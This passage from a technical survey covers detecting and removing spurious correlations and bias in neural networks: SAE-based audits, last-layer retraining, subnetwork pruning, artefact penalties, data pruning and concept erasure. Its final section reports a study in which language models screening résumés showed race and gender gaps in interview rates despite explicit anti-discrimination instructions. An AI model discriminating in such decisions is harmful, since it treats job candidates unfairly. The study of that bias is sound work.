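| CelebA | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| NICO++, 75% | 24% | 55% | 72.9% |
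| NICO++, 90% | 24% | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| NICO++, 95% | 24% | 61% | 74% |

The results were stable across four separately trained SAEs. They also seem slightly better than GH-ESD's results on NICO++. But GH-ESD's numbers come from another paper, in which Domino did better on Waterbirds than it does here, so small differences between the papers are not informative.

Domino and FACTS look for a trained classifier's errors, while ConceptScope examines the training data directly, so it can find a bias even if no test images contradict it. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtles were on beaches and 15% were underwater. Across ImageNet and SUN397, a collection of scenes, ConceptScope also found associations between necklaces and mannequins, bridegrooms and East Asian settings, and ice rinks and New York City. It found an average of 2.45 bias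 concepts per class.

To check whether such biases in the data affect models, Choi and Lim sorted ImageNet's validation images by how strongly they showed the target and bias concepts, and ran 34 image classifiers on them. Accuracy was highest when both kinds of concept were strong, lower when only the target concepts were strong, and lowest when neither was. This is consistent with the classifiers using the bias concepts, but photographs in unusual settings may also be harder for other reasons. Replacing the bias concept in an image, such as the beach behind a turtle, would be a more direct test.

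ConceptScope also depends on how well CLIP represents a concept. Its features predicted CelebA's facial attributes with an F1 score of 0.81, but emotions with a score of only 0.55. For medical images, Choi and Lim recommend training the SAE on images from that field, possibly with a different underlying model.

### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs often do worse than simpler methods when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues summarise two large evaluations from 2025. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 text classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the language model's activations, even when training data were scarce or partly mislabelled.

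In the second, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, including asking a language model whether the text contained the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than an SAE at getting a model to write about a concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research lower priority.

Peng and colleagues accept these findings but argue that they concern the wrong use of SAEs, because the researcher specifies the concept in advance in every task. This puts an SAE at a disadvantage, since it computes its features from the activation and can only lose information in the process. Someone who already suspects a gender bias should therefore train an ordinary probe or build counterfactual pairs. In their view, SAEs are most useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept to look for,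 because an SAE, unlike a probe, produces a list of candidates.

Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues for finding what makes people click on news headlines. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the features that predict clicks, and uses a language model to describe them. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Movva and colleagues also applied SAEs to the human ratings used to train chatbots. They found that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to give lower ratings to responses that emphasised environmental sustainability, although nobody had labelled either factor in the data.

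An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work. Once a feature has suggested a concept such as "headlines about protests", a researcher can label the headlines for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. If the feature was misleading, the hypothesis should fail.

This protects against false findings but not against missed ones. If an SAE never isolates an attribute, that attribute won't be on the list of candidates and nobody will test it. Researchers at the Bank of England, for instance, failed to localise race with SAEs. SAEs lose information, which makes them poor detectors of known concepts and could also limit what they discover. The evidence for their advantage in discovery is also fairly narrow, since Movva helped to write both the headline study and the paper defending SAEs, and the SHIFT judges knew the bias in advance. Still, the distinction between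 detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones explains why an SAE that detects gender less well than a probe can be worth running when no one has thought to check for gender.

### Plausible features in random networks

Features that look meaningful are weak evidence that a model has learned anything. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it had not corrected for the number of spots tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures in research on neural networks. Heatmaps, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

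The paper cites Heap and colleagues, who found apparently interpretable SAE features in untrained language models. According to Chanin, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random features match trained SAEs on automatic descriptions, probing and causal editing.

This is partly because random layers preserve much of the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer easily beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes were trained to identify parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers beat the ones on the random copies.

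The same reasoning applies to gender. The word "she" may still be detectable after passing through random layers, so finding a feature for female pronouns is weak evidence about what the model has learned. A classifier that used those random layers could still be biased, because it could base its decisions on the pronoun. A bias audit should therefore focus on whether the feature changes the classifier's decisions.

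Several controls can help to answer the salmon objection. The most direct is to repeat the whole analysis on B copies of the network with random weights, and compare the results using

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where T is the score from the real network, such as a probe's accuracy, and T_b is the score from random copy b. If none of 20 copies matches the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This tests whether training produced the result. Comparing a trained SAE with a random dictionary on the same network tests whether the SAE contributed anything.

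The false positives in the salmon study came from multiple testing, which matters even more with a large dictionary. If a researcher tests 65,000 features for a correlation with the model's errors, about 3,250 will pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance. A Bonferroni correction removes most of these, and the researcher can check the rest on new data.

Retraining the SAE from a different random start is another useful check. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur between training runs. Large SAEs are not necessarily more dependable. When Gadgil and colleagues compared the features of a large SAE for Gemma-2-2B with their closest matches in other runs, the average similarity was 0.27, where 1 means identical. A feature that appears in only one run may still be real, but an audit based on a single SAE could easily miss it.

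A researcher can test whether a feature affects decisions by removing it and comparing the effect with that of removing random features, as Vitry and colleagues did with their concepts. SHIFT partly meets this standard because its gains appeared on a balanced test set that was not used to choose the features. Removing 55 of the 67 features at random would show how much the human judgements contributed.

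Removing a feature can also have no effect even though the model uses the attribute, because another part of the network may compensate. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem by changing the input, so every part of the network receives the change. They are also the better final check on a feature's description because they do not depend on the SAE.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them. That fits the role Peng and colleagues propose for SAEs. A list of candidate biases can contain many false ones, as long as someone tests each candidate before acting on it.

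## Removing bias by retraining or pruning the network

If an audit shows that a bird classifier relies on the background, its developers could collect more photographs of waterbirds on land and train a new classifier. That can be slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for smaller repairs. Some methods refit a single layer, switch off part of the network or penalise a known artefact. Others remove the training examples from which the model learned the shortcut. Most of these repairs start with a trained network, unlike methods that give extra weight to a first model's errors.

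### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced the weights of a network's last layer and left the rest of the network alone. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train a network in the standard way on the biased data.
2. Take a held-out set with group labels. Keep every example from its smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each other group.
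3. Discard the network's last layer and fit a new one to these balanced examples, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random samples and average the weights.

Half of the waterbirds in the balanced set are on land, so the background no longer predicts the class and using it doesn't make the new layer more accurate. The table compares DFR with group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example.

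| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR does about as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets. Average accuracy falls partly because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works.

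The examples for refitting should be new to the network. Kirichenko and colleagues got worse results when they reused training data. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) suggest in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that a network can memorise its few training photographs of waterbirds on land, so its activations on them are a poor guide to new photographs of the same kind. In a plot of Waterbirds activations, the rare groups were more clearly separated from the common ones for unseen images than for training images.

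### What the biased network had already learned

DFR's success suggests that the biased network could already recognise birds and that its last layer gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds data scored 73.8% on the worst group with ordinary backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. Another network, trained on data with no exceptions to the correlation between bird type and background, scored 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start scored 95.5%, so biased training had done little to reduce the networks' ability to recognise birds.

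However, these networks started with ImageNet weights and may have learned about birds from that training. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious cue. The bottom half showed something harder to recognise, such as a coat or a dress, and always matched the class. When the digit matched the class 99% of the time, a network with a refitted last layer could identify the bottom half almost as well as one trained without the digits. Even when the digit always matched and the original network scored 0% on the worst group, refitting worked well for coats and dresses.

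### When a new last layer is not enough

Refitting can't recover a feature that the network never learned. In the two-halves experiment, this seems to have happened when the bottom half showed a car or a truck and the digit matched the class every time. The network could classify every training image from the digit, which was the easier feature, without learning to tell cars from trucks.

The same study found a milder failure on ImageNet. When an image had the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Refitting also lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%.

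A network might also represent the valid and spurious features along similar directions. Let v be the direction for the bird, s the direction for the background, and θ the angle between them. A last layer that ignores the background can use only the part of v at right angles to s, which has length

$$\lVert v \rVert \sin\theta$$

At 90 degrees, the layer keeps the whole signal. At 10 degrees, it keeps about 17%, which random variation between images could easily drown out.

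It is unclear how often such mixing happens. Vitry and colleagues suspected it when a Colored MNIST model became less accurate after they suppressed colour concepts while it was running. But Kirichenko and colleagues, using their own version of that dataset, could still read the digit's shape from biased networks with close to the best possible accuracy. Refitting may therefore work in some cases where subtracting a concept does not, because the new layer can learn from the balanced examples which combination of numbers to use.

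DFR also needs someone to identify the bias before labelling the balanced set. A slice discovery method can supply approximate groups, as Domino's slices did for CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a follow-up by Qiu and colleagues that avoids the balanced set by giving more weight to high-loss held-out examples.

### Finding an unbiased subnetwork

If a network contains both useful and spurious features, it might be possible to switch off the parts that carry the spurious ones. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, do this with a method called BISE. They leave every weight unchanged and give each neuron, or each filter in an image network, a number m_i. The neuron's output h_i then becomes

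$$\hat h_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } m_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } m_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

Training adjusts only the m_i. Since an on-off switch has no useful gradient, the method computes each update as if the switch were a smooth function. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} r_j\,\ell_j + \gamma\, I(\hat b, b)$$

where ℓ_j is the loss on example j and r_j is its weight. In the second term, an extra classifier tries to predict the spurious attribute b from the network's final activation. I measures how much its predictions b̂ reveal about b, so the term favours switching off neurons that help this classifier.

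The weights r_j make exceptions to the spurious correlation count for more. With C classes and a share ρ of examples that fit the correlation, each example that fits gets weight 1/(Cρ) and each exception gets (C − 1)/(C(1 − ρ)). For ten classes and ρ = 0.997, the weights are about 0.1 and 300. In a comparison at ρ = 0.99, weighting alone gave 96.0% accuracy, the second term alone gave 91.1%, and both together gave 96.1%. The second term mainly allowed the method to remove more of the network.

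BISE can also work without labels for the attribute. De Moura Matos and colleagues train another network for a single pass, so that it learns little besides the shortcut, and use its predicted class in place of b, much as uLA does with its biased classifier. They tested this on BiasedMNIST, where each digit usually appears on its own background colour.

The table gives accuracy on test images where digit and colour are unrelated. The final column shows the effect of also training the weights of the remaining neurons.

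| Training images that fit the correlation | Standard training | BISE, colour labels | BISE, no colour labels | BISE, colour labels and further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 75.1% | 92.2% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 90.4% | 95.9% |
| 99.9% | 10.0% | 15.7% | – | 60.5% |

At 99.7%, BISE raised accuracy from 66.1% to 90.4% without colour labels. The researchers used an unbiased validation set to choose the best version of the subnetwork, but taking the last version gave 90.0%. Using the validation set made a larger difference on CelebA, where accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.5% with it and to 85.1% without it.

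Removing filters at random or those with the smallest weights never improved on the original network, so the gains don't come simply from making the network smaller.

At 99.9%, the original network did no better than guessing, and BISE could extract almost nothing useful from it. Another pruning method reached only 19.9% accuracy even with unbiased training data, which suggests that the network contained no good subnetwork. BISE also performed poorly when each digit had two spurious background colours. On images where neither colour matched the digit, it raised accuracy only from 5.2% to 7.7%.

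Even a successful subnetwork can retain information about the spurious attribute. A classifier trained on the final activations identified the background colour 97.6% of the time before pruning and 82.1% afterwards, compared with 10% for guessing. The pruned network relied less on colour but kept most of the information about it.

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le et al., 2025) also searches for a subnetwork without using group labels, but it relies on how the network's activations cluster. Like GEORGE, it assumes that a biased network's activations cluster by spurious attribute as well as by class. It selects a subnetwork that groups images by class alone.

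### Penalising an artefact

When an audit finds a specific artefact, fine-tuning can penalise the model for using it. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2023) describes a four-step cycle for doing this and applies it to skin lesion classifiers. First, a person finds an artefact, such as a plaster next to a harmless mole, by looking at clusters of heatmaps or at the model's concepts. Software then helps locate the artefact in other images. The developers fine-tune the model with the penalty, then test it on images with the artefact pasted in. They can repeat the cycle for the next artefact.

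One of the penalties, *right for the right reasons* (RRR), adds a term to the usual loss:

$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda\,\big\lVert M(x) \circ \nabla_x\, \ell(x, y) \big\rVert^2$$

The mask M(x) is 1 for pixels in the artefact and 0 elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. If small changes to the artefact would change the model's loss a lot, the gradient there is large and so is the penalty. Pahde and colleagues used a rescaled version for stability and compared it with a-ClArC, which adds the artefact's direction to the activations of all images during fine-tuning, so that the artefact no longer helps to tell the classes apart.

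The researchers also planted an artefact by adding a piece of text to some images of one class. RRR raised a ResNet-18 model's accuracy from 35.6% to 75.7% when every test image contained the text, but lowered its accuracy on the original test images from 89.5% to 84.8%. A VGG-16 model's accuracy on images with the text rose only from 19.1% to 32.4%. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layers and concluded that this was not enough to correct such a strong shortcut. When RRR was used to correct for real plasters, the ResNet-18 model's accuracy on test images with a plaster pasted in rose by only 0.3 points.

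Heatmaps were a poor guide to whether a correction had worked. For an EfficientNet model, a-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the planted text from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the share of the heatmap on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. RRR cut that share to 24.6% but reached only 65.9% accuracy, so someone who checked only the heatmaps would have chosen the less effective method.

Labelling artefacts by hand is slow, so Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) automate much of it in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. They fit a direction to the activations of a few known examples, rank the remaining images along it, have a person check the highest-ranked ones, and refit the direction with the corrected labels. For rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays, this found examples that the existing labels had missed. A mask cannot isolate a brightness change that affects the whole image,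 but a penalty can target the change's direction in the activations.

The same paper warns of "collateral damage" when a network represents an artefact and a valid feature together. For example, the features that respond to suspicious colours in a lesion may also respond to normal differences in skin tone, so suppressing the response to skin tone could weaken the response to suspicious colours.

*MaskTune* (2022) masks the image regions a trained model relies on and fine-tunes the model on the masked images, forcing it to use other features. Nobody has to inspect the model to identify an artefact, but the masked feature may not be the spurious one. For example, a model that correctly relies on a bird's shape would have to learn from images with the shape hidden.

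### Removing the examples that teach the shortcut

Developers can also remove some of the training data and retrain the network. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a few examples can be responsible for most of a spurious correlation. They drew a line through 100 training images of one class in CIFAR-10 (0.2% of the training set), then tested the model on images of a second class with the same line. The model almost never confused the two classes when the 100 training images were easy to classify without the line, but when they were hard, it assigned nearly all the test images to the wrong class, because the line was most useful where the object itself was difficult to recognise.

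This suggests removing the hardest examples. In a gender recognition task on CelebA, 10% of the men in the training data wore glasses and none of the women did. Removing the hardest tenth of the images of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of those images, starting with the easiest, did not help. Because the hard images with glasses were spread among other hard images, the researchers could also remove the hardest images in each class without knowing who wore glasses.

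Just Train Twice does the opposite and gives the hardest examples extra weight. Either approach can work, depending on how strong the shortcut is. In Waterbirds, the background is so predictive that the hardest images are mostly exceptions to the correlation, such as waterbirds on land, and removing them would strengthen the bias. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels there to remove only hard examples that fit the correlation. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. Someone dealing with an unknown bias may not know how strong the shortcut is, and choosing the wrong approach could make the bias worse.

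Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, avoid using difficulty as a guide. They estimate how much each training example helps or harms the model's predictions on each validation example, then average these effects within each group. The score of training example i is

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_{g,i}}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

where τ_{g,i} is the example's average effect on group g and ℓ_g is the model's loss on that group. Suppose two groups have losses of 2 and 0, and a training example has an effect of −0.5 on the first and +0.5 on the second. The first group gets 88% of the weight, so the score is about −0.38. D3M removes every example with a negative score and trains a new model.

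Auto-D3M, a version of D3M that uses no group labels, finds validation examples in each class that depend on different training examples from the rest, and treats them as a group. It raised worst-group accuracy from 57.9% to 81.0% on Waterbirds and from 45.9% to 83.8% on CelebA's blond-hair task. With group labels for the validation set, D3M reached 87.2% and 90.0%. The standard model was 17 points worse on Waterbirds than Kirichenko and colleagues' model, so the improvements are more informative than the final scores.

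*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* computes separate difficulty scores for the spurious and valid features. Ordinary scores mix the two, so a common bird can look difficult just because of its background. Using both scores to select 10% of the Waterbirds training set, about 480 images, raised a standard model's worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points without group labels.

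Data pruning is more often used to save computation than to remove bias. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

### What each method needs

| Method | Labels for the bias | Data | Access to the network | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels for a small held-out set | Held-out examples | Final activations and last layer | Minutes, even for ImageNet |
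| BISE | Optional | Original training set | Activations and gradients in every layer | Repeated passes through the training set |
| Artefact penalties | Which images have the artefact, and often where | Training images | Weights and gradients | 10 passes in *Reveal to Revise* |
| Removing the hardest examples | None for a weak shortcut, group labels for a strong one | Full training set | None | Full retraining |
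| D3M | Optional | Full training set | None | About 100 models to estimate effects, then full retraining |

Last-layer retraining is the obvious first choice when someone knows the bias and can label a small set of examples. It takes little compute and also helps diagnose the problem. If accuracy on the worst group is still low after retraining, the network may never have learned the valid feature, and repairing it will probably require changing earlier layers.

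BISE learns few parameters but can still need many passes through the data. On BiasedMNIST, it learns 240 switches for a network with 531,210 weights. Its default schedule takes about 100 passes to set the switches and about 550 more to train the extra classifier, while the original training took 80 to 100. Training the extra classifier for one pass at a time instead of 50 cuts the total to about 110 and worked almost as well at the 99% correlation (95.9% accuracy instead of 96.1%). The smaller network also takes less computation to run. On CelebA, it needed less than half as many operations per image.

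*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested methods that try to make a trained network forget harmful examples without full retraining, including further training on the remaining data. The spurious correlation persisted afterward.

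## Erasing an attribute from activations

Last-layer retraining, pruning and artefact penalties all change the network's weights. Another option is to edit the activations while the model runs, so that later layers can make less use of the biased attribute. Vitry and colleagues did this with the concepts their search had flagged, and SHIFT did it with SAE features. *Concept erasure* changes the activations so that a classifier can no longer predict the attribute from them. It cannot discover a bias, so it can only be used once somebody has named the attribute and has inputs labelled with it.

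### Removing a direction by projection

Suppose that w is a direction of length one along which photographs with water differ from photographs with land, and that a is the activation for one photograph. Its position along w is w·a. To remove the background with as small a change as possible, we need the point closest to a whose position along w is zero. That point lies straight back along w, so it has the form a − tw for some distance t. Because w·w = 1, its position is

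$$w \cdot (a - t\,w) = w \cdot a - t$$

which is zero when t = w·a. The edited activation is therefore

$$a' = a - (w \cdot a)\,w$$

This operation is a *projection*. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (2, 1), then w·a = 2 and a′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new position along w is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

A common choice for w is the difference between two groups' mean activations, scaled to length one. Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, tried this on image classifiers. Within one class, such as landbirds, they subtracted the rarer group's mean activation from the more common group's, then projected the resulting direction out of the network's layers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.5% to 84.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 64.8% on CelebA, without retraining. Both results are still well below group DRO's.

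The best Waterbirds result used a separate direction for every layer and position in the network, while the best CelebA result used a single direction, chosen on validation data, throughout the network. This choice had a large effect on UTKFace, a set of face photographs where the class is gender and the spurious attribute is age. A single direction raised worst-group accuracy from 74.3% to as much as 79.7%, while separate directions lowered it to about 50%.

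### When no linear probe can find the attribute

Projecting out one direction stops a probe that relies on that direction, but another probe might still recover the attribute from other directions. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) derives the exact condition under which every linear probe must fail.

A linear predictor computes Wa + b from an activation a. A constant predictor ignores the activation and always outputs b. The result covers *convex* losses, for which the loss at the average of several predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Let z be the attribute, with one group for each of its values. No linear predictor of z can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, under any convex loss, exactly when

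$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid z = i] = \mathbb{E}[a] \quad \text{for every group } i$$

In other words, all the groups must have the same mean activation.

One half of the proof takes two steps. Convexity means that replacing every activation in a group with the group's mean can only lower the loss or leave it unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Wa + b,\, z)\big] \;\ge\; \sum_i P(z=i)\;\ell\big(W\,\mathbb{E}[a \mid z=i] + b,\; i\big)$$

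If every group mean equals E[a], the prediction on the right is the same for every group. The right side is then the loss of a constant predictor, so the linear predictor on the left can't achieve a lower loss.

The other half of the argument starts with the best constant predictor under cross-entropy and adds a small weight on the activation. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference between one group's mean activation and the mean for everyone else. If these means differ, a small step down the slope lowers the loss, so a linear predictor beats the best constant one.

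With two groups, projecting out the difference between their means is enough to make the means equal. It usually isn't the smallest edit that does so. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the edit with the smallest mean squared change. For an attribute with two values, its formula reduces to

$$a' = a - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

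where δ is the difference between the group means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit still moves each activation along δ, but it calculates the distance differently, relying more on coordinates that vary little for other reasons.

Suppose the means differ by (1, 1), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 4. Projection, applied after subtracting the overall mean, moves the activations by a mean squared distance of 2.5, while LEACE moves them by 1.6. Both methods equalise the means, but the smaller edit should do less damage to whatever else the activations encode.

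The guarantee applies to the edited layer. For deep networks, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to each layer in turn, a method they call *concept scrubbing*.

### Four points that linear erasure leaves alone

Equal means can still leave the attribute in plain view of a nonlinear classifier. Four equally common activations are enough to show this:

| Activation | Group | Product of the coordinates |
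|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | A | 1 |
| (1, −1) | B | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | B | −1 |

Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove and leaves every point unchanged. The product of the coordinates still separates the groups perfectly, and a neural network can separate them without multiplying. The outputs of two neurons that compute ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(−x − y) add up to 2 for group A and 0 for group B. Later layers of a network could therefore recover the attribute immediately after a linear method was used to erase it.

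The theorem covers only convex losses, and the share of correct answers isn't one. On the same four points, a straight line that separates (1, 1) from the rest, and assigns only that point to group A, classifies three points correctly, while a constant answer gets two right. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy, which is convex, would still give both coordinates a weight of zero.

A classifier with several classes can also bring the attribute back. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use an arrangement like the four points, with one cluster in each quadrant. A linear classifier with class weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) assigns a different class to each quadrant by choosing the highest score. Anyone who sees the predicted class then knows the group. Choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score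 is a linear function of the activation.

They also prove that this can't happen when the attribute and the class are both binary and the classifier belongs to a simplified family that outputs only two possible probabilities. That is somewhat reassuring for a task such as separating professors from nurses, but less so for one with 28 occupations. The multiclass result shows that a leaking classifier can exist for data arranged in such regions, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

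### Kernel erasure and its gaps

One response is to add products of coordinates to the activation and erase the attribute from the longer list. In the four-point example, the groups have different means in the list (x, y, xy), and projecting out the third number makes the means equal. This hides the groups from linear probes, but a nonlinear classifier can still distinguish them using x and y. *Kernels* add such features implicitly. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs as a dot product in some larger space of features, and different kernels correspond to different features.

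In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used several kernels to remove gender from GloVe vectors, an older way of representing words as lists of numbers. Their method trains an eraser against a classifier that predicts gender in the kernel's feature space. A small network then maps the result back to ordinary word vectors.

Before erasure, every kernel classifier could tell male-associated words from female-associated ones more than 99% of the time. Afterwards, a classifier that used the same kernel as the eraser was right between 49% and 75% of the time on average, depending on the kernel. But other classifiers could still recover gender. A neural network with one hidden layer did so with 97% accuracy whichever kernel the eraser had used. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, the matching classifier scored 59%, but even a polynomial classifier with different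 settings scored 98%.

Kernel erasure reduced the measured association from 1.56 to about 0.74 in a standard test of whether men's names are closer than women's names to words for scientific fields. A purely linear eraser achieved the same reduction, so the kernels made no difference to this form of bias.

### Matching whole distributions

Later methods try to make the groups indistinguishable to any classifier. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which looks for a linear projection after which the groups have the same distribution, not just the same mean. It measures the difference between distributions by comparing the similarity of inputs within each group to their similarity across groups. With the similarity function (kernel) it uses, this measure is zero only when the distributions are identical.

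On the four points, dropping the second coordinate would meet this standard. Both groups become {1, −1}, so no classifier can tell them apart, but everything else that the second coordinate encoded is lost too. LEOPARD lets the user set how many dimensions to keep. Keeping fewer erases more of the attribute, but also more of everything else. One version applies LEACE first, because approximately matching the distributions doesn't guarantee that the means match exactly.

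Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, found a way to keep more of the other information. They train an encoder e that turns an activation x into a code z, and a decoder d that has to rebuild x from z and the attribute c. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert x_i - d(e(x_i),\, c_i)\big\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z, c)$$

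HSIC measures dependence and is zero only if z and c are independent. The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the code doesn't have to contain it, and the second term penalises the code if it does.

The four points again show why this should work. Let the code be the first coordinate, x, which is independent of the group. The second coordinate equals x in group A and −x in group B, so the code and the group together are enough to rebuild the original point, and the code has lost only the information about the group. Simai and colleagues prove in general that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is exactly independent of the attribute, then no classifier can recover the attribute from the code, and no other attribute-free code computed from the activation keeps more information about the activation.

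### How much gender remains in the biographies

Real training reaches neither condition exactly, so the erasure has to be tested. Simai and colleagues used Bias in Bios, with activations from BERT. After erasure, they tried to predict gender from the codes with three kinds of nonlinear classifier (a neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour method). These were 54.3% to 56.8% accurate, at most 3.1 points better than always answering "male", since 53.7% of the biographies in their version of the data are of men. Classifiers of the same kinds predicted profession with 73.3% to 75.4% accuracy, compared with about 80% from the original activations.

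The strongest earlier method, Obliviator, lost far more. The table gives approximate results at similar gender accuracy. Obliviator's range covers versions with and without access to the profession labels, while the new method never uses those labels during erasure.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
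| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers trained each configuration five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. The LLaMA result also retains noticeably more gender information than the BERT result.

A more sensitive test found traces of the attribute that the classifiers could barely use. Simai and colleagues tested whether the codes were statistically independent of the label on two sets of tweets labelled by dialect. None of 20 tests detected dependence with 1,000 tweets, but with 5,000 tweets, 13 of 20 did on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. Every test on the original activations detected dependence, even with 1,000 tweets.

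Some loss of profession accuracy is probably unavoidable. The theory assumes that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping, but gender and profession are correlated in these biographies. A code with no information about gender could not identify every nurse and surgeon correctly, because knowing someone's profession gives some information about their gender. In a simulation, the researchers made one of three useful factors increasingly dependent on the attribute. The method erased the attribute every time and kept the two unrelated factors, but it lost more of the third as its dependence on the attribute grew.

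Such codes are also hard to use inside a running language model. When Simai and colleagues replaced the final activations of Qwen2.5-7B with reconstructions, the text became unusable. Its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the original model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Reconstructing the activations without changing the attribute did similar damage, so small reconstruction errors caused the problem, not the erasure. The method is therefore easiest to use for training a new classifier on stored activations. To influence a model that is writing text, the researchers instead kept the original activation and added only the difference between two reconstructions, one for each value of the attribute.

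### Hiring prompts that defeat anti-bias instructions

Erasing gender from stored biographies is easier than stopping a chatbot from using gender in a decision. The main study of the harder problem is Karvonen and Marks's *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave language models real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each résumé appeared in several versions that differed only in the names and pronouns used to signal race (Black or White) and gender.

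The prompts also told the models not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks used four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles, and averaged the results. One explicitly prohibited discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups. In a simple setting like those of earlier studies, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

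The instructions stopped working once the prompt resembled a real hiring task. The researchers added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company culture from its careers page. In some tests they also said that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White candidates grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only yes or no.

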